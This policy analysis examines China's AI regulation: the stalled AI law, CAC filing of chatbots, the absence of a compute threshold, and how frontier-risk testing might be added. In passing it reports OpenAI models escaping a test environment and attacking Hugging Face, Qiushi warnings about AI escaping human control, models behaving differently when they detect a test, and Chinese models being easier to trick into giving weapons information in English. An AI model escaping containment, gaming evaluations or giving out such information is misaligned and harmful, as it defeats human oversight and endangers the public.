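China has discussed a national AI law for years without publishing an official draft. A 2017 development plan set 2025 as the target date for a basic system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a regulatory system for AI safety.

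Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* (2025) traces how the law then moved through the official plans up to 2025.

| Date | Official position |
|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | The State Council's annual plans list a draft AI law among the items being prepared for the legislature |
| 2025 | The State Council's plan no longer names the draft and instead promises to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI" |
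| 2025 | The legislature's own plan asks departments to research and draft such legislation promptly, with debate "as appropriate" |
| 2026 | Official legislative plans call for comprehensive AI legislation, according to Legal Daily |
| 31 July 2026 | The planning agency promises to speed up the legislative process for the AI law |
| 3 November 2026 | The planning agency promises to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle |

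Observers disagreed about the change in 2025. China Briefing describes it as the removal of a comprehensive law in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules. Zhang Linghan, who led the scholars' draft that named compute, denied that the law had become less important. In an article translated by Geopolitechs, Zhang argued that the new wording made room for several coordinated laws and that plans often change this way. The Company Law amendment, for example, was missing from some annual plans but still passed.

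Zhang had an interest in the project continuing, but the argument about procedure is still sound, and the government's statements in 2026 partly support it. In July, Jiang Yi of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, spoke specifically of an "AI law" (人工智能法), TMTPost reported. A month later, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. None of these statements gives a date for a draft.

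The plans also leave open which systems the law would single out. One public proposal came from a group of deputies to the national legislature, led by Quan Heng of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. According to Geopolitechs, the deputies wanted to sort AI *applications* into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk categories, much as the EU does for AI systems with particular uses. The published summary has no separate category for very capable models. The proposal has no more official standing than the academic drafts, but it shows that even supporters of a comprehensive law may prefer to base it on how AI is used.

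### The planning agency's November statement

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the planning agency's department for innovation and high technology, made the November statement. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (Phoenix AI Research Institute, 2026), a Chinese news commentary, quotes its main sentence in full. Wang promised to speed up AI legislation, support the development of "core elements" such as data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important uses, and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI.

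The phrase "whole life cycle" matters most for frontier risk. The filing rules mostly take effect when a company launches a service, whereas life-cycle standards could also apply during training and to models that are never released to the public. But Wang did not explain what developers would have to do at each stage or whether the standards would be mandatory.

The commentary presents the statement as a system of safety rules covering data, computing power and algorithms, which goes beyond what Wang said. In the sentence it quotes, Wang names computing power only as something to support. Wang does not suggest that using more of it would bring extra duties.

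Wang also said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden on companies, the government would offer transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try products under supervision with looser rules.

The commentary adds that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for experiments with "trigger-based supervision" (触发式监管). The phrase generally means that regulators wait to act until a defined event or risk arises. The trigger could be an incident, a complaint, a certain number of users or a dangerous capability, but the quoted passage mentions none of these.

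Security incidents earlier in the year probably made the subject more urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the attack. *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (韩, 2026) reports that Wang said a Chinese model had helped with an international incident. Wang concluded that countries should work together on safety standards, vulnerability reports and early warnings. The incident gave the government reason to worry about advanced AI but also to keep promoting open Chinese models.

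### Loss of control in *Qiushi*

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping had already called for measures to prevent loss of control over AI and for AI to always remain under human control. He named laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the tools.

Four months later, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, used stronger language. 青原 (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

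*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article also notes that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing AI development.

The rest of the essay supports the more cautious reading. It is about international cooperation, and the warning is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Its practical measures repeat Xi's list. It recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, so work on the most serious danger would not come first.

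青原 proposes no compute threshold or capability test. The essay describes computing power as something poorer countries lack and others should help them obtain. It calls for safety "red lines" without specifying any, and argues that it is hard to predict what advanced agents will be able to do using conventional technical assessments. That is a problem for any fixed trigger, whether it is based on the number of operations or on test scores.

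*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a July commentary on the journal's website, raises a more direct problem for the existing filing tests. 钟言 discusses the attack on Hugging Face and argues that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps in ways its designers never imagined, so what it finally does may be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe. 钟言 asks leading companies to add guardrails to frontier models and wants clear limits on what agents may decide, but doesn't suggest how regulators should determine which models count as frontier.

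## Why filing: the explanations compared

China's binding rules, from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 measures on AI companions, apply filing requirements to services offered to the public, and none uses training compute as a criterion. The two proposals that mentioned computing power, the scholars' draft law and the first AI Safety Governance Framework, created no duties.

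In other respects the cases differ. The agencies softened their draft on generative AI in 2023, but the companion measures gained fines between draft and final text. The ethics measures apply to development as well as to services. A good explanation of China's approach therefore has to account for four things:

- The CAC wrote its public-opinion test in 2017 and 2018, years before ChatGPT.
- In 2023 seven agencies exempted AI that is not offered to the public.
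- Chinese regulators are willing to use numerical thresholds (for companion users) and to regulate research (through ethics review).
- They still did not adopt a compute threshold after the United States and the EU had done so.

When the agencies signed the Generative AI Measures in July 2023, no major jurisdiction had a training-compute threshold in force, so the drafters had no established alternative to reject. President Biden's executive order, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, followed that October, and the EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Leaving compute out looks more like a choice in the 2025 content standard and the 2026 measures, because their drafters could look at the American and European examples.

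### What officials have said

The government's question-and-answer text on the Generative AI Measures gives three reasons for issuing them: to carry out instructions from President Xi and the Party leadership, to help generative AI develop in a healthy way, and to implement existing laws. It also lists the problems the technology had already caused: false information, violations of personal information rights, threats to data security, and bias and discrimination. All of these problems can arise when people use a service, whatever the size of its model.

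This is a reason to regulate services, but not to leave out a compute threshold. No known official document explains that omission. The explanations below are inferences that scholars and analysts have drawn, or that follow from their arguments, and officials have not confirmed any of them.

### Control of public speech

Many specialists begin their explanation with the Communist Party's wish to control what the public reads and hears. Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China acted early on AI mainly because it feared losing control over public discourse. Sheehan and Singer take a similar view of the binding rules, and the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls control of information the government's top priority. On this account, duties begin at launch because a model that nobody outside the company can use does not affect public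 opinion.

Zhang traces the concern to Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance. In April 2018 Chinese app stores temporarily removed it for spreading inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its algorithms, which recommended videos by popularity and personal taste without judging their quality or truth. The authorities ordered corrective measures, including human oversight to align the content with socialist values. Seven months later the CAC issued the provisions that applied the public-opinion test to internet services in general.

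The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how recommendation algorithms and deepfakes threaten official control. An algorithm that chooses different news for each reader can displace the top stories that officials want everyone to see, and deepfakes can make fabricated material look authentic.

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are good evidence for this explanation. According to the Asia Society paper, they were partly a response to public anger about unfair online prices and the treatment of delivery workers. The rules impose duties in both areas, but the CAC requires a company to file only if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

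The same paper notes that the Generative AI Measures require a security review of public-facing services but no outside check for algorithmic discrimination. That contrast is weaker now because the 2025 content standard gives discrimination almost as much weight as political content.

Chatbots fit the explanation less well than news feeds. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that a chatbot giving one user a forbidden answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen weakens the Party's control much less than a viral post would. Yet officials review chatbots more strictly than video feeds, and ChinaTalk infers from this that officials see generative AI as the greater threat.

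The two views may describe different periods. ChinaTalk's interviews date from the spring of 2024, when the review was still new. The Carnegie paper dates from mid-2025. By then the CAC had accepted 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and the paper takes the increase as a sign that officials had become more confident that companies could control what their models produce.

A larger difficulty is that China could review chatbots for political content and also require companies to report very large training runs. The wish to control speech explains why China has filing, but not why it has no compute threshold. Someone who holds this view can reply that the CAC wrote most of the rules and is mainly concerned with online content. The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap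 for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). But that reply relies on a second explanation, about the agency itself.

### Tools the CAC already had

The CAC may have used filing for AI mainly because it already had a filing system. Zhang sees "a clear path dependence" in its rules. She traces it from the State Council's general measures on internet information services, first issued in 2000, through more than 30 sets of rules on online content, to the security assessments of 2017 and the algorithm filings of 2022.

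Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has done most to develop this account. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he describes the algorithm registry as a tool that grew into a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance. He notes that some provisions of the early rules, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. But by applying the rules, the CAC learned how to regulate AI companies, including what information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible.

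Events in 2023 partly support this explanation. The April draft on generative AI relied on the security assessment from the 2018 provisions, in which the police also have a role. Some Chinese lawyers called the review that followed "security assessment 2.0", according to ChinaTalk. The arrangement was temporary, and after the final Measures came out, the CAC alone ran a separate review for large models, with test accounts and repeated rounds of questions. As one lawyer put it, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

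The CAC therefore started with the tools it already had, but then built a new procedure that the published rules barely described. If it could do that, it could also have asked companies how much compute they had used. Habit is therefore a better explanation for the repeated use of the public-opinion test than for the lack of a compute threshold.

The division of work between agencies may be part of the explanation. Han Xuzhi, a drafter of the scholars' law, argued that the existing rules cover services because the CAC's remit is limited. Duties on training would affect industrial policy, research and computing infrastructure, which belong to other ministries. Those ministries had also become more influential. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, signed the Generative AI Measures directly after the CAC and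 ahead of five other bodies, and that the order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese system.

But the limits of the CAC's remit cannot fully explain the choice of filing. The industry ministry has authority over AI development, and its 2026 ethics measures don't mention training compute either.

### Protecting an industry short of chips

A third explanation is that the government left training alone to help Chinese companies catch up. Zhang, who gives the fullest version, argues that the state has little reason to regulate AI companies strictly because it also invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. American export controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022, intensified the rivalry between the two countries and gave the state even less reason to be strict.

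Zhang thinks the Generative AI Measures matter mostly for the signal they send. Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion and watch closely for what the leadership wants, so they read a mild text as a cue to treat the industry leniently. Investors read it as a sign that it is safe to return. In 2023 the government badly needed investors. Its earlier campaign against technology companies had cut their market value by more than $1 trillion, and youth unemployment had passed 20%.

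She finds support in two later events. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect, the CAC cleared 11 companies to launch their services. That November, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with an AI image generator could have copyright protection. The presiding judge said in an interview that such protection would encourage people to use AI in creative work.

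The Carnegie Endowment paper places the same events in a longer cycle, in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and put growth first when they feel vulnerable. In late 2022 the economy was weak, ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and the chip controls seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI development. When the CAC was writing its draft, nobody knew that the controls would at first do less damage than people feared. They did less because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

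This account applies fairly directly to compute. A threshold would have put extra duties on the companies with the most chips while the state was trying to give companies more computing power. The Generative AI Measures encourage companies to share computing power, and by March 2024 Chinese authorities were offering start-ups vouchers for AI computing, according to a Financial Times report that Zhang cites.

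The timing counts against a strong version of this explanation. The filing duty for algorithms took effect in March 2022, seven months before the chip controls. The CAC's strict draft on generative AI, published in April 2023 when the shortage still looked very serious, already regulated public services rather than large models. Concern for industry probably helped to narrow that draft, but it can't be why the rules applied to public services in the first place.

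A compute threshold would also be a lighter burden than filing for most companies. California's threshold would probably cover no Chinese model at present, whereas 1,245 services had completed filing by the end of October 2026. A government that cared only about reducing the burden on industry would replace filing with a high compute threshold. But China would almost certainly add a threshold on top of filing, and the extra burden would fall on the few companies that the government most wants to succeed.

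The system is more lenient about some duties than others. The lawyers Zhang interviewed in December 2023 described a lighter procedure than those who spoke to ChinaTalk a few months later, and the Carnegie paper calls the technical requirements "still highly burdensome". Zhang's account is more convincing on matters other than content, such as copyright, where she expects the authorities to treat large AI companies leniently.

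Yao Xu, an AI governance researcher at Fudan University, defends product-level regulation on more practical grounds. In Fudan University's interview *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao says that most countries place most liability on products and applications because anyone can download an open model and it is hard to connect later harm to its developer. Yao is discussing liability, but the same reasoning supports requiring service providers to file. It is especially relevant in China, where leading developers publish their models' weights.

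Yao also argues that regulation and development do not conflict, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies. With nearly 800 models filed at the time of the interview, Yao thought it worth discussing whether the filing procedure needed reform. This counts against the view that industry prefers filing.

### Doubts about compute as a measure

Chinese regulators may have avoided compute thresholds because compute is a poor guide to risk. The best-known critics of such thresholds are outside China. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 against relying on fixed compute thresholds, and Caputo argued in January 2025 that they would become less useful as developers found other ways to improve their models. Neither was trying to explain China's choice.

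Caputo points out that regulating by compute kept the regulator's task small. Governments can track the scarce chips and energy that large training runs need, and only a few companies can afford such runs.

These advantages shrink if progress comes from other sources, such as longer reasoning during use or training data written by other models. More companies could then reach the frontier, and a small regulator would no longer know which ones to examine. Caputo considers other triggers, including the quantity or sensitivity of a model's training data, but the growing use of AI-generated data could weaken those too.

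DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which by the company's own figures roughly matched V4-Pro with less than half the training compute, supports part of this criticism.

However, this cannot explain the 2023 Measures, because the first widely used reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and early 2025. Chinese experts were also still interested in computing power in 2024, when both the scholars' draft and the first version of the safety framework included it.

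This explanation fits the later record better. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. That September, TC260 issued the second version of its framework, which Sheehan and Singer describe as a response to reasoning models and the spread of open models, among other advances. The new version does not use computing power to grade risk. TC260 may have concluded that compute had become a worse measure of risk, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

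Two further facts cast doubt on the explanation that regulators rejected compute because it measures danger badly. Regulators with that concern would probably have required direct tests of dangerous abilities instead, but the filing standard includes none. They also adopted user counts for AI companions, which are just as rough a measure. Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold only to decide whom to examine first, and a rough measure can still be useful for that.

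The Asia Society's sympathetic 2024 paper predicted that a full Chinese classification of AI would "inevitably" consider the scale of models, the size of their user base and the risks of particular uses. Two years later, a binding rule takes account of the number of users, but none takes account of model scale.

Chinese officials may have another reason to welcome doubts about the importance of training compute. If large training runs matter less, so do American chip controls, and Caputo notes that the controls would then handicap companies such as DeepSeek less. This gives China an interest in promoting those doubts, but it doesn't show that they influenced its rules.

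### Whether filing already regulates frontier models

All four explanations assume that China lacks something the EU and California have. But filing arguably already serves the purpose of a compute threshold, because officials test the country's most capable chatbots before the public can use them.

ChinaTalk hints at a comparison with SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, by titling its article on the registry "SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics". The article never compares the two. It argues that Chinese regulators get access to generative AI products before launch and can block those that don't satisfy them. It suggests that a licensing system could become "a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks" than simple registration.

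The comparison is still worth making, because the two procedures are strong in different places.

| | Large-model filing in China | SB 1047, as passed and vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of public generative AI services, whatever the model's size | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million |
| When duties begin | Before public launch | Before training |
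| Who examines the model | The company, then CAC offices | The developer, with yearly outside audits of its compliance |
| Main harms | Forbidden content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights | Mass-casualty weapons, very damaging cyberattacks and similar harms |
| Power over release | The CAC can withhold the filing number | No licence; developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the state can sue |

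China's system gives the regulator more power to stop a release than SB 1047 would have. A Chinese company needs the regulator's agreement before launch, whereas SB 1047 would mostly have left Californian developers to judge their own models. ChinaTalk reports that the CAC appears to stay in contact with providers after launch, as it does with social media platforms.

Filing does very little about the harms that concern people who work on frontier risk. For *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models. All of them showed some trace of official "information guidance", the Party's policy of shaping opinion by choosing what people do and don't learn. Yet the researchers warn that some of the models, especially older Qwen models and DeepSeek's, could help people find out how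 to make explosives, poisons and chemical weapons.

They also found that several Chinese models were easier to trick into giving dangerous information in English than in Chinese, possibly because developers put most of their effort into the language that Chinese officials and users read. The researchers used models that are freely available online, which may have fewer safeguards than the companies' filed chatbots. Even so, the results show that a model can follow the Party's line closely and still give out dangerous information about weapons.

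Filing also misses models that companies don't offer to the Chinese public. Zhang quotes Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, as saying that companies had introduced 238 large language models in China by January 2024, while only about 40 had approval. Many of the others may have been research projects or business tools, which don't need approval. Zhang warns that this exemption leaves industrial uses, experiments and research largely unregulated, and finds this particularly alarming because fraud is already widespread in the Chinese market. ChinaTalk adds that companies may respond to the review by selling to businesses or launching abroad first. A capable model could therefore have many users before the CAC examined it.

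Filing therefore regulates frontier models only in a limited sense. It controls the release of the most capable public chatbots in China, but officials mainly check for errors that a much weaker model could also make.

### Whether filing builds capacity for later

A more modest claim is that filing gives the state skills and procedures that it could later use against frontier risk. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) lists the tools that Chinese rules have created: disclosure requirements, ways to audit models and technical performance standards. Sheehan argues that regulators can use these tools for different purposes and that they gain experience with each new set of rules. In the web version of the paper, Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding that can support later regulation.

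Caputo goes further and suggests that China may be the country best equipped to regulate AI if compute no longer identifies the most capable models. If many companies can build such models, a regulator will need to track many developers, which the CAC already does through the algorithm registry.

The CAC extended the registry from news feeds to deepfakes and then to chatbots, which supports the argument. Adding questions about pathogens or malware to the existing tests would look like a smaller change than the move from video feeds to chatbots.

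But checking for dangerous capabilities would require different expertise. CAC staff can read a chatbot's answer about Chinese history and decide whether it is acceptable. They would need a biologist to judge whether an answer would really help someone make a pathogen more infectious, and some of the knowledge involved is secret. In the United States, the nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to the Asia Society's 2026 briefing.

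The Asia Society briefing finds no equivalent in China. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the agencies with power over advanced models don't know how to test them, and the people who do know lack that power. In China the CAC can block a service, but no single body both specialises in frontier risk and has authority across the fields involved. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions and does not test models itself. Its members and other Chinese institutes include capable evaluators, but they seem to lack the links to biosecurity experts and police channels needed for classified testing.

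Other evidence suggests that China would have much to build. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that its system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. Late that year, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that new official guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

According to the Asia Society briefing, the filing system works with technical bodies such as China's computer emergency response centre. That centre also helped produce the second version of the safety framework, which covers weapons and loss of control. This connection is promising because some of the people who understand these risks may already be close to the filing procedure, even though the procedure doesn't include consulting them about those risks.

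The capacity argument is stronger for administration than for science. The CAC knows how to collect documents from thousands of companies, obtain access to their models and make the companies wait. It has much less experience in finding out whether a model is dangerous, and it won't gain that experience from more filings of the current kind.

### Whether control and safety can share one procedure

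Some of the disagreement about filing arises because 安全 can mean either safety or security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety still differ in fundamental ways, and disputes the view that they are converging. It names Sheehan among those who see the Chinese term coming to include international concerns, including existential risk.

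Both sides have a point, because the aims overlap but differ. The Party has reason of its own to fear an AI system that escapes human control because, as Sheehan and Singer put it, such a system would also escape the Party's control. But the Party has less reason to share the view, common among Western researchers, that the public should be able to see the results of safety tests.

If the CAC added a second set of tests to large-model filing, a company would still submit its chatbot and documents as it does now. Officials would ask the chatbot about politics, while specialists used the test accounts to see whether the model could plan a cyberattack or help with a toxin. The company would receive a filing number only if the model passed both sets of tests. For public services, this would require a new standard and people able to apply it, but no new trigger or agency.

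The existing tests would help because they apply to a model's unfiltered answers, so companies have to change the model itself. These changes seem to last. Colville and colleagues report that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance, even from versions of DeepSeek that others had "uncensored".

The uncensored versions had lost many of their refusals, but their answers were still slanted. A safety test that mostly rewarded a model for refusing dangerous questions might therefore do little to make open models safer, because users could remove the refusals after downloading the weights. The second safety framework recommends keeping knowledge about weapons out of the training data, which would be harder for users to undo.

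Sharing a procedure could also create conflicts. Content review takes staff and time, and one lawyer told ChinaTalk in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up. If officials had to clear hundreds of services every few months, the slower and more difficult tests might get less attention. A company could also learn to treat both sets of questions as an exam to pass. That may be tolerable in a review meant to keep forbidden sentences from the public, but it is more dangerous in a test of what a model can do, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

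The CAC could limit the work by reserving the second set of tests for the most capable models. It would then need to identify those models before testing, and training compute is one of the few figures available at that point. Filing could therefore be combined with a compute threshold. Every public service would go through the content review, and the specialists would also test those built on very large models.

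Even this combined system would leave out a model that its developer never offered to the public, since no company would file it. To cover such a model, China would need a duty that begins during development. The ethics review measures come closest, but under them the developer chooses who conducts the first review.
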